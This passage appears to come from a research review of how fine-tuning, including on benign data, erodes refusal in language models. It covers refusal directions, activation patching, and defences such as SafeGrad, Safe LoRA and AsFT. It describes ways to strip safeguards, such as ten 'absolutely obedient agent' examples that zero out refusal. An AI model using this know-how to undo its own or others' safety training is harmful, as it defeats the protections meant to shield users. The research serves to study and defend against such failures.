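- Geometric distortion: the directions themselves turn, and activity becomes concentrated in one or two of them.
- Task-safety interference: training pushes hidden states along the refusal directions instead of around them.

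Interference was measured by projecting the task-driven change in the hidden state onto the refusal subspace, then dividing the projection's length by the length of the whole change. For a random change in Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio would be about √(4/4,096), or 0.03, because the refusal subspace has 4 dimensions and the hidden state has 4,096.

RefusalGuard builds on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which leaves all the original weights fixed and trains small edits to the hidden states at chosen layers. RefusalGuard adds a penalty on the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace. The table compares the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B in a stress test with harmful training data.

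| Measure | Before | ReFT, no penalty | ReFT with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with refusal subspace | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Size of projection (relative) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Subspace drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| ASR | 7% | 41% | 12% |

The original weights were the same in all three columns, so the 34-point rise in ASR came from changed hidden states reaching unchanged weights, although the training data were harmful. The last two columns differed only in the penalty, so it accounts for most of the refusal the model kept. Making the penalty five times stronger brought the ASR back to 7% but lowered the utility score from 0.772 to 0.749. The score without a penalty was 0.781.

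Some of the measurements supporting the three mechanisms are weaker evidence than they look. Alignment is the length of the projection divided by the length of the whole state, which barely changed, so alignment and projection size are almost the same measurement. An alignment of 0.91 also implies that four directions out of 4,096 hold 83% of the state's squared length, which is surprisingly high.

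A bigger problem with the evidence for distortion is that at least some of the reported figures must be wrong. Asif and Amiri report that the most active of the four directions held 31% of the activity on average before training and 53% afterwards, while the entropy, a measure of how evenly the activity is spread, fell from 1.384 to 1.252. By their own definitions, the average entropy cannot exceed 1.377 when that average share is 31%, or 1.208 when it is 53%.

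They measured subspace drift at five layers, from layer 8 to layer 24, and found the most at layer 16, the middle of the network. Du and colleagues found more drift in the later layers of the LLaMA models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found the same in guard models, which screen text for harmful content. In that paper, benign training on Alpaca raised the overall ASR from 9.2% to 17.1%, and the drift was concentrated in roughly the last third of the layers. These profiles don't show where the damage began, because each hidden state carries forward changes from all the layers below it. Large drift near the output can therefore begin with small changes much earlier.

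Asif and Amiri also fine-tuned on benign data, comparing RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA. The ranges cover three sets of harmful prompts.

| Model and training data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 34–39% | 4–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 33–38% | 4–5% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 35–40% | 5–6% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
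| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 39–46% | 5–7% | 78.0% | 74.3% |

RefusalGuard preserved nearly all of the refusal but lowered accuracy by about two to four points. The benign runs have no ReFT condition without RefusalGuard's penalty, so part of the drop may come from using ReFT instead of LoRA.

After training on ten harmful examples, Llama's attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench was 70.5% with LoRA and 0.9% with RefusalGuard. Two other methods that act on hidden states, Circuit Breaker and RepBend, gave 23% and 12%. Math accuracy on GSM8K fell as ASR fell, from 76.0% with LoRA to 73.0% with Circuit Breaker, 70.5% with RepBend and 67.0% with RefusalGuard.

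### Truthfulness and refusal in the same attention heads

Changes aimed at a different goal can shift the hidden states that refusal relies on. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied methods for making models more truthful. Two published methods raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but also made the model answer more harmful requests.

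Mahmoud and colleagues trained a minimal adapter on false answers, which gave them a single direction that made the model less truthful. Pushing the model the opposite way made it more truthful, but most of the gain came at strengths that also broke refusal. At a strength of 2, accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.6%, and the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 2.2%. At a strength of 3, accuracy reached 20.2% and the ASR 27.9%. At 5, they were 26.1% and 74.8%.

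They traced the connection to individual attention heads. They silenced one head at a time and measured how much the log-probabilities of a false answer and a true answer fell. If the false answer's fell more, they counted the head as supporting falsehoods. They then did the same with harmful prompts, comparing refusals with harmful replies. Some heads supported both falsehoods and refusals, and the adapter that made the model more truthful also weakened the refusal heads.

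A single attention head in this model has well over a million weights, so two behaviours could have no highest-ranked weights in common and still depend on the same head's output. Measuring overlap between individual weights would miss this connection.

Mahmoud and colleagues also disabled the 20 of 1,024 heads with the strongest overlap, and the ASR rose sharply. This confirms that the heads matter for refusal, but not that the overlap matters, because disabling 20 refusal heads that play no part in falsehoods might have had the same effect.

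They offer the overlap as an explanation for the harm from benign fine-tuning as well. Learning a task suppresses the heads that support wrong answers, and refusal weakens along with them. In their experiment on common-sense questions, full fine-tuning raised the ASR on AdvBench from 0.8% to 9.2%, and LoRA raised it to 2.9%. They then used a sparse autoencoder to separate the refusal features from the others in the shared heads, and prevented training from changing the refusal features. The ASR ended at 0.6%. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 75.1%, close to the 76.4% for LoRA. (The paper claims a gain of about 19 points over full fine-tuning, but the seven scores it lists for full fine-tuning average 68.7%, which makes the gain about six.)

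The protected model also scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA than the original model, 36.5% against 34.8% on one measure, without losing refusal. The original methods interfered with refusal, but this result suggests that modest gains in truthfulness do not require weakening it, although the paper's title implies a trade-off.

### Whether one direction captures refusal

Arditi and colleagues describe one direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their experiments show that changing it can switch refusal off or on, but leave open whether other directions could do the same. Later work found several that can.

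Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for cones of directions in the hidden states. A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding a few perpendicular directions in non-negative proportions. They drew 256 directions from each cone and tested, for each direction, whether removing it from the hidden states made the model answer harmful requests. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested.

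Refusal directions also vary with the kind of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, estimated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Pairs of directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have cosines of about 0.02, so most of the categories are related but distinct. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues explain this with a core of features shared by all refusals and other features specific to each category.

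Recognizing harm may involve another direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens just after it. Under some jailbreaks, a model can fail to refuse a request that it still represents as harmful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. One direction can be enough to control refusal because most refusals use the common core. It is less reliable for measuring drift, because a model could keep the same average projection on that direction and still stop refusing requests in one category of harm. This might explain ProCon's weak result on LLaMA3 with the mild penalty, but nobody has tested it.

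### Whether drift is the cause

Restoring the lost projection repairs some models but not others, which suggests that the loss does not explain all the damage. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) tested this repair on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after making them comply with harmful requests in different ways. It worked well on models whose refusal direction had been deliberately removed and partly on models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful replies. It had essentially no effect after supervised training on such replies.

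The reinforcement-trained models kept much more of the original projection than the supervised ones but complied just as readily, so refusal can fail without a large loss of projection. Guo and colleagues instead locate the decisive change after benign fine-tuning in the final layer. Kabir and Tiganj caution that restoring one direction cannot by itself show whether a safety representation survived. They also did not repeat training with different seeds, and they used only harmful data.

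A test that isolates upstream drift has to hold the later weights fixed. One could fine-tune a model on benign data, run it on harmful prompts, and insert its middle-layer hidden states into the original model at every token of the prompt and reply. If the original model then stopped refusing, the changed hidden states would be the cause. Adding a random shift of the same size to the original hidden states instead would show whether the direction of the change matters.

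Activation patching can have a partial effect. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) scores it by how far it moves the gap between the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliance token. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the behaviour of the run that supplied the hidden state.

Sharma and Trivedi used a similar design in *Representational Inertia* (2026). They took hidden states from six models that had not yet had safety training and fed them into the later layers of the safety-trained versions. Refusal fell in all six, almost to zero in two. In some models the effect was strong even when the swap happened about a third of the way through the layers, leaving most of the safety-trained layers to run. Five of the models still gave mostly coherent replies, so the swap had not simply broken their computation.

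These results show that a model can fail to refuse when the inputs to its later layers change, even if the weights in those layers stay the same. But the inputs came from models without any safety training, and benign fine-tuning may not move hidden states nearly that far. Sharma and Trivedi also point out that a successful swap does not show where training stored the behaviour. The later layers may have learned something about refusal that cannot overcome the older representation.

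In the control run of their freezing experiments, Lee and colleagues froze Llama's top 18 layers and trained only the layers below on harmful data. Refusal disappeared. The upper layers still had the same weights that had produced refusals before, so the changed hidden states reaching them must have caused the failure.

For purely benign data, the closest evidence comes from prefix tuning, which erodes refusal even though it leaves every weight fixed. However, a prefix feeds new vectors into the attention blocks of both early and late layers, so it does not isolate the effect of changed hidden states arriving from earlier layers. Repeating the control by Lee and colleagues with only benign examples would isolate that effect, but none of these studies includes that experiment.

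## Refusal signals that survive but no longer decide the output

Refusal can also fail when a harmful prompt's hidden states still carry signs of harm in the later layers. Those layers may still raise the score of "I'm sorry" as they did before fine-tuning, but the model will answer if the score of a word that begins an answer is now higher.

Researchers use "routing" to mean the step from recognizing harm to refusing. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of political censorship in Chinese language models, gives a working definition by which an experimenter can infer routing when an intervention changes the reply but not the model's detection of the topic. Guo and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning breaks refusal mainly at this step.

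### Refusal after 100 harmless examples

They started from the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, either as released or after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 refusals. They then trained all the weights on 100 to 5,000 harmless examples for five epochs. GPT-4o mini judged the models' replies to HEx-PHI prompts. The table shows results for Alpaca, averaged over two seeds.

| Model and extra refusals | ASR before | ASR after 100 | ASR after 5,000 | MMLU before | MMLU after 100 | MMLU after 5,000 |
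|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 48.5% |

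Extra safety training did not prevent the collapse. Results were similar after training on 100 Dolly examples (65% to 80%) and for a Llama model that had learned to refuse through preference optimization instead of supervised training (67%).

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild by comparison, which is fair for the Qwen models. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, and after 100 examples, the Qwen models had lost 6% to 10% of their lead over guessing. The Llama models had lost 31% to 42% of theirs, and after 5,000 examples they scored only three to six points above guessing.

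To test whether refusal is fragile just because the model learned it last, Guo and colleagues trained separate models on other material and then fine-tuned them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. The first round of training raised Qwen's score on questions about news articles from 32.1 to 39.4, and the Alpaca examples lowered it only to 37.9. Llama's score rose from 44.6 to 46.2 and then fell to 39.8, below where it began. Recent learning therefore held up much better than refusal in Qwen, but not clearly so in Llama.

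### Sharpness in the last layer

Guo and colleagues used Fisher information to look for the weights involved. For each weight matrix they computed the gradient gᵢ of the log-probability of a recorded reply, and averaged over N examples:

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

The largest eigenvalue of F, which the researchers call sharpness, shows how strongly the log-probability responds to a small change in the weights along the most sensitive direction. They measured it for refusal on 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and for ordinary knowledge on 100 questions from SciQ, a science quiz, paired with the correct answers.

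Extra safety training reduced the sharpness for refusal about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but increased it in the last ones. The largest increase, by a factor of 11.2, was in the matrix that writes the last MLP block's output to the hidden state. For SciQ, the sharpness of the same matrix increased by a factor of only 1.2. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a narrow pathway near the output, which fine-tuning disrupts.

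Part of this contrast comes from the measure itself. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p. The square of this gradient is 0.0001 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5, which is 2,500 times as large. Any training that makes the recorded refusals less likely therefore tends to raise their measured sharpness, wherever in the model the damage occurred. The correct SciQ answers stayed fairly likely, so this effect would raise their sharpness less.

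The location of the change is more informative than its size. Making refusals less likely should raise the measure in every layer, but it fell in the middle layers, so something specific to the last layers must have changed. However, sharpness does not explain why the first few steps of fine-tuning did so much harm, because it was low when fine-tuning began. A theory of drift based on Fisher information would also have to explain how the sharpness arises.

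### Refusal rises, but compliance rises further

To see what the layers compute, Guo and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. They took the hidden state after each layer ℓ, at the position where the reply begins, and converted it to token scores as if it had come from the last layer:

z(ℓ) = W · normalize(h(ℓ)),

where W is the final vocabulary matrix. The difference between the highest-scoring refusal token and the highest-scoring compliance token gives a margin, which is positive when refusal is ahead.

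In the model trained on 10,000 refusals, the refusal score climbed through the late layers and overtook the compliance score near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still climbed through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score started to climb earlier and reached a higher level, so the refusal score never exceeded it.

This is the most direct evidence that a refusal signal survives benign fine-tuning, but it covers only harmful prompts. Some of the rise might also occur on harmless prompts, because refusals often begin with common words such as "I".

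In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared harmful and harmless prompts in 18 pairs of models with 1 to 27 billion weights, each pair made up of a base model and its chat version. They measured how much more each block's output raised the refusal score on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. This contribution from the MLP blocks increased with chat training in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the positive MLP contribution in the median base model and 64% in the median chat model. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and chat training did not consistently improve detection.

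Weng and colleagues also changed the output of earlier attention blocks, which shifted the final refusal score. Resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift. So in an intact model, late MLP blocks play a large part in turning recognized harm into refusal, which is consistent with where Guo and colleagues found the rise in sharpness. But Weng and colleagues did not study what benign fine-tuning does to these blocks. Their read-out also favours late layers, because earlier hidden states may carry a refusal signal in a form that the final vocabulary matrix can't decode.

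Other work has found that routing involves more of the network. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B detects the relevant content around layers 15 and 16. One attention head then writes a signal that other heads amplify, which pushes the model towards refusal.

Pushing a model's hidden states along a harmfulness direction also has a different effect from pushing them along a refusal direction. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Pushing along the harmfulness direction turned "No" into "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left "No" in place. The second result is limited evidence that the two are separate, because "No" resembles a refusal and the refusal direction may favour the word itself. In a LessWrong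 summary of the work, Zhao and colleagues add that the model's internal judgement of harm survived fine-tuning that taught it to accept harmful instructions.

None of this explains why training on recipes and grammar exercises should raise the compliance score on a request for malware. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, suggest a possible mechanism, although they studied facts instead of refusal. In their simplified model, the input vector for fact i is

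kᵢ = √α·μ + √(1 − α)·eᵢ,

where μ is a part that all inputs share, eᵢ is specific to the fact, and α sets how much they share. Training on new facts moves the hidden state of every old fact by roughly −α times the average error on the new ones. If the new answers all pull in one direction, the old hidden states all shift that way together. The new answers then outscore the old ones, even though the model still stores the old facts. Removing a single direction from each weight update in a real language model brought many of the old facts back.

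Harmful and harmless requests share features such as the chat format and the wording of instructions, and nearly every Alpaca reply goes straight to an answer. Fine-tuning could therefore raise the scores of answering words on all requests. Palit and colleagues also found that recall of old facts could partly return as training on new ones continued. This resembles the dip and recovery in safety that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw during LoRA training, but the causes may differ.

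### What patching the last layer can show

Guo and colleagues present activation patching as proof that the last layer causes the loss of refusal. They patched the safety-trained model's hidden states into the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, and only at the position where the reply begins. Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the difference in margin.

That figure is close to guaranteed because only the final normalization and the vocabulary matrix come after the last layer, so the patch supplies almost the finished output. It would restore nearly everything even if fine-tuning had done all its damage in the first layer. The missing 3.1% presumably reflects small changes that fine-tuning made to the normalization and the vocabulary matrix. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching a component at a given layer already includes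 the effect of restoring every layer before it. Lee and colleagues therefore treat a last-layer patch as a ceiling and compare other layers against it.

The effect of patching states from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one grew with depth and became dominant at the final layer. If fine-tuning had done all its damage in the lower half of the network, a restored state inserted halfway up should have passed through the remaining layers and produced a refusal. Patching in the other direction gave the same pattern. This suggests that changes in the late layers account for much of the loss of refusal.

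However, the patch covered only one position. Later attention blocks could still use the fine-tuned model's states at all the other tokens, which may have undone the repair. This could be one reason why Lee and colleagues, who patched every token, recovered refusal in the middle layers, though their setup also differed in using harmful data and LoRA. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on new invented biographies and found that the changes in its hidden states began in the bottom layers and spread upwards. The evidence for a late failure is good, but it does not show that refusal always breaks in the last layer.

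### Training data with little gradient conflict

Some researchers attribute the harm from benign fine-tuning to a minority of examples whose gradients conflict with refusal. If those examples were the whole explanation, leaving them out should keep refusal intact. The table gives Guo and colleagues' full results for Llama, with two methods of ranking Alpaca examples. Method 1, from *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024), compares their gradients with those from openly harmful data. Method 2, from Guan and colleagues, identifies outliers among the benign examples.

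| Extra refusals in Llama's training | 100 random examples | 100 least conflicting, method 1 | 100 least conflicting, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing the least conflicting examples lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in five of the six comparisons, though never below 52%, and raised it in the sixth. Conflict in the starting gradients affects how much refusal is lost, but refusal can collapse even when the examples aren't chosen for high conflict.

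The choice of data probably matters more when training is gentler. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), He and colleagues got an attack success rate above 70% with 100 benign examples selected for conflict, but only 13% with 100 random ones. Guo and colleagues' random examples already gave 63% or more, so selecting the data could raise the rate far less.

"Least conflicting" is also a relative term. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) found that the direction that improves Llama-2 on Alpaca and the direction that makes it less safe had a cosine above 0.3 across many layers and epochs. If Alpaca as a whole works against refusal, its least conflicting examples may still do so a little.

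Conflict can also appear later in training, when a ranking made at the start no longer applies, as in the two-weight example of interference. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) found conflict throughout training, but a quarter of its training data were harmful. Guo and colleagues rule out a narrower claim, that benign fine-tuning is dangerous only when the data contain unusually conflicting examples.

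### How little it takes to restore refusal

Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families after the 100-example runs. After the 5,000-example runs, 50 safety examples were enough. Zheng and colleagues saw refusal change just as quickly in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Ten examples that taught the model to see itself as an "absolutely obedient agent" cut its refusal rate on AdvBench from 100% to zero, and training on ten refusal examples raised it back to about 99%.

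Guo and colleagues report general ability before and after repair only for the 50-example repair. Among models fine-tuned with LoRA, no score on three tests fell by more than 0.7 points. Scores fell further after full fine-tuning of the models that had learned from 10,000 refusals. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama dropped 10.6 points and Qwen dropped 13.0. Their other scores mostly held up, but Llama's MMLU score was already low before the repair.

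Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, also measured performance on the fine-tuning task. They fine-tuned models to write SQL database queries, solve GSM8K problems or summarize dialogues (SAMSum). They then trained each model for ten epochs on a single refusal, to the question "How can I bypass system security checks?"

| Model and task | ASR at start | ASR after task training | ASR after one refusal | Task score after task training | Task score after one refusal |
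|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQL | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0% | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0% | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAMSum | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0% | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQL | 12.1% | 27.0% | 9.7% | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 12.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAMSum | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 73.9 | 73.6 |

The repaired Llama models refused at least as reliably as the original and performed the task as well as the models that had lost refusal. Because the same weights could do both, these results point to interference rather than a trade-off between refusal and task performance.

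The repaired models answered fewer harmful prompts than the originals, so they may also refuse more harmless questions that sound dangerous. The task scores would show whether a model refused everything, but not whether it had become too cautious about chemistry or computer security. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding more safety examples made the models only slightly safer and began to lower task scores.

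Fast repair is weaker evidence that the old refusal mechanism survived, because the model might be learning to refuse from scratch, if refusal is easy to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient from one general refusal points in much the same directions as the average gradient from 256 of them, so a single example can stand in for many. Base models already contain the refusal circuits that Yu and colleagues found. A better test would be to train a base model and a fine-tuned one on the same ten refusals and see whether the fine-tuned model recovers refusal faster than the base model learns it.

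Lee and colleagues restored refusal without teaching it again from new examples. After short LoRA training on harmful data, limited to the attention matrices, they removed the two strongest directions from each weight update. Refusal returned to between 76% and 100% in four models. Removing two random directions never raised it above 26%, although those directions also accounted for less of the update. The method worked less well after longer training. When Llama was trained for eight epochs instead of three, it regained only about a third of its original refusals.

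Guo and colleagues also tried leaving the fine-tuned Llama's weights unchanged and starting each reply with a fixed refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", for the model to continue. The ASR fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model trained on 256 refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained on 10,000. They take this as a sign that the safety representations were still intact. But *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that even base models with no safety training usually continue safely after such an opening. The drop shows that much of a reply depends on its first few words, a pattern a model can learn from ordinary text.

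### LoRA and sharpness-aware training

If sharpness near the output makes refusal fragile, limiting it should help. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM). ASAM looks for weights whose loss stays low throughout a small neighbourhood, roughly

minimize over θ: the maximum of L(θ + ε) for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ,

with the neighbourhood scaled to the size of each weight. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

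| Model and extra refusals | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 | ASAM, 100 examples | ASAM, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 2.4% | 44.8% | 63.3% | 68.5% |
| Llama, 256 | 24.5% | 58.8% | 77.6% | 67.3% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 11.0% | 31.2% | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen, none | 4.5% | 9.1% | 32.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen, 256 | 0.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 2.5% | 16.7% | 24.5% | 34.2% |

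ASAM helped Qwen considerably after 100 examples but did little for Llama. One likely reason is that L here is the loss on the benign data, and finding weights where the Alpaca loss is flat does not necessarily make the refusal loss flat.

LoRA protected every model better, but its ASR also rose in all six by 5,000 examples. Some of the early protection may be due to how little training had taken place. With 100 examples and batches of 32, LoRA made only about 20 updates to an adapter that initially had no effect.

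The longer LoRA runs are also the clearest case of refusal failing while general ability survives. The Llama model trained on 256 refusals went from answering no harmful prompts to 58.8% of them, while its MMLU score fell by only two points. Full fine-tuning on the same data had lowered that score by 36 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the late failure to accumulated drift that eventually overwhelms the refusal pathway, but they infer this from attack success rate and accuracy and did not track sharpness through the LoRA runs.

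A different approach targets the compliant answer instead of the refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) located weights that models use to write harmful content and removed them before LoRA training on Dolly. After training, harmfulness scores were lower with the removal than without it, by 88% in Llama-3.1-8B, 59% in Qwen2.5-14B and 32% in Qwen2.5-32B. The removal may not make these models refuse more often, but it makes their compliant answers less harmful.

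## Updates kept orthogonal to safety directions

A more careful version of the inference from separate weights considers directions in weight space instead of sets of weights, so it allows refusal and ordinary tasks to share every weight. If only a few directions affect refusal, an update orthogonal to them (at right angles to each one) should leave refusal intact, whichever weights it changes.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its refusals depend only on the sum a + b. The safety direction is (1, 1), which raises both weights equally. The direction (1, −1) raises a and lowers b by the same amount, so training can move the weights any distance along it without changing the sum or affecting refusals. The two directions are orthogonal even though both involve both weights, so comparing only which weights they involve would show complete overlap.

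Most of the objections to the original version do not apply to this one. An update with no component along any direction in which the refusal loss has slope or curvature leaves that loss unchanged to second order. Several groups have therefore built defences that project updates, keeping or discarding the part of each update that lies along chosen directions. These defences depend on finding the right directions and on those directions remaining correct as the model trains.

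### Removing the part that opposes refusal

To make an update g orthogonal to a safety direction s, one subtracts the component of g along s:

g′ = g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) s.

If g = (3, 1) and s = (1, 1), then g·s = 4 and ‖s‖² = 2, so g′ = (3, 1) − 2·(1, 1) = (1, −1).

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula during training. At each step, it computes the gradients of the task loss and of a safety loss, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on a set of safety examples have moved from the original model's. If the two gradients conflict, it removes the conflicting component from the task gradient. It then adds the safety gradient to the update.

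SafeGrad was tested on Gemma-3-4B as it was fine-tuned to classify sentiment, with harmful examples making up 5% to 25% of the data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe replies to between 35% and 54% of harmful prompts. With SafeGrad, it did so for 3% to 4%, and task accuracy averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Projection may not explain all of the improvement. When 5% of the data were harmful, mixing safety examples into the training set worked about as well, with 3.1% of replies unsafe against 3.3% for SafeGrad. At 25%, mixing left 37.5% of replies unsafe, compared with 4.2% for SafeGrad.

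The formula has little to remove when the data is benign. The task and safety gradients had a cosine of 0.02 without harmful examples, so on average they were slightly aligned and the method would leave the task gradient unchanged. At the first step, the safety gradient is zero because the model is still identical to the original, where the safety loss is at its minimum. The safety gradient appears only after the model has begun to drift, and it then pulls the model back toward the original.

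### Keeping the part that follows safety training

Other defences do the reverse. They find the directions in which safety training moved the weights and keep later updates along those directions. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract the weights of a base model from those of its chat version, one matrix at a time. If V is the difference, they replace the LoRA update ΔW in selected layers with

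ΔW′ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ ΔW,

which is meant to keep only the part of the update that lies in the directions V spans. They do this in the layers where the projection would change the update most, about 11% of layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After training on Alpaca, the Llama-2 model scored 1.06 for harmfulness on GPT-4's scale of 1 to 5.

The formula cannot explain this result, because the matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2 are square. For a square V, the inverse exists only if V has full rank, and everything in front of ΔW then multiplies out to the identity matrix, which leaves ΔW unchanged. Any effect must have come from rounding or some detail of the implementation.

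The faster version, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries, did slightly better, but it isn't a true projection. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, it multiplies the update by ‖V‖/4,096, averaged over all directions. That factor reaches 1 only if safety training changed a typical weight by about 1, which is many times the usual size of a weight. In the chosen layers, the method therefore mostly shrinks the update, which may account for much of its protection.

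Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the same difference between chat and base weights, which they call the alignment direction. They split the update into a part along this direction and a part orthogonal to it, and penalise the orthogonal part during training:

loss = task loss + λ‖ΔW_orthogonal‖².

The table gives the share of unsafe replies to harmful prompts, followed by task accuracy.

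| Training data and models | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News classification, no harmful data, Llama-2-7B | 2.4% / 82.9% | 2.4% / 82.9% | 1.6% / 83.0% |
| News classification, average over 0 to 20% harmful data, Llama-2-7B | 21.5% / 83.3% | 6.8% / 81.0% | 4.1% / 83.8% |
| Average over four tasks, 10% harmful data, Llama-2-7B | 35.5% / 63.1% | 14.5% / 62.2% | 6.9% / 65.6% |
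| News classification, 10% harmful data, average over four models | 43.1% / 88.3% | 12.2% / 84.8% | 7.6% / 87.8% |

AsFT's gains are good evidence that restricting an update can protect refusal with little loss in task performance. Nearly all of these gains appeared when the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. On purely benign data, ordinary fine-tuning damaged refusal so little that AsFT had almost nothing to prevent.

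Yang and colleagues also shifted the weights of three models, either along the alignment direction or along a direction found by training on harmful data. The models stayed safe under shifts 13 to 67 times as large along the alignment direction as along the harmful-data direction. Directions therefore differ greatly in how much they matter to safety, as the refined inference assumes.

AsFT lets training move the weights freely along the alignment direction and penalises movement orthogonal to it, which is the opposite of keeping updates orthogonal to safety directions. If the alignment direction is a single vector in a space with billions of dimensions, nearly all of a typical update is orthogonal to it, so the penalty is close to a general limit on how far the weights can move. Yang and colleagues also tried penalising only the part of the update along the alignment direction, and unsafe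 replies stayed common, but that penalty restricts almost nothing. A penalty of equal strength on the whole update would have been a more informative comparison.

One of their variants, which follows the inference more closely, finds harmful directions by training on harmful data and then steers fine-tuning orthogonal to them. Averaged over five dataset sizes, it reduced unsafe replies from 14.8% to 9.0% without lowering accuracy. AsFT reduced them to 3.2% in the same setting.

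*SaLoRA* (2025) projects features instead of weights, so that what the adapter adds stays orthogonal to the original model's safety features. *CSULoRA* (2026) keeps the part of an adapter that lies inside an estimated safety subspace and weakens the rest instead of deleting it.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) gives some reason to expect separable safety directions. When safety training used LoRA, the similarity between its directions and the main directions of the model's weights was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. This helps explain why safety training can leave general ability intact. It is weaker evidence about how later task training affects safety, because that training need not follow the main directions.

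### Testing whether the safety subspace is specific to safety

Safe LoRA and AsFT assume that the difference between a base model and its chat version captures something specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025; ICLR 2026), using two Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

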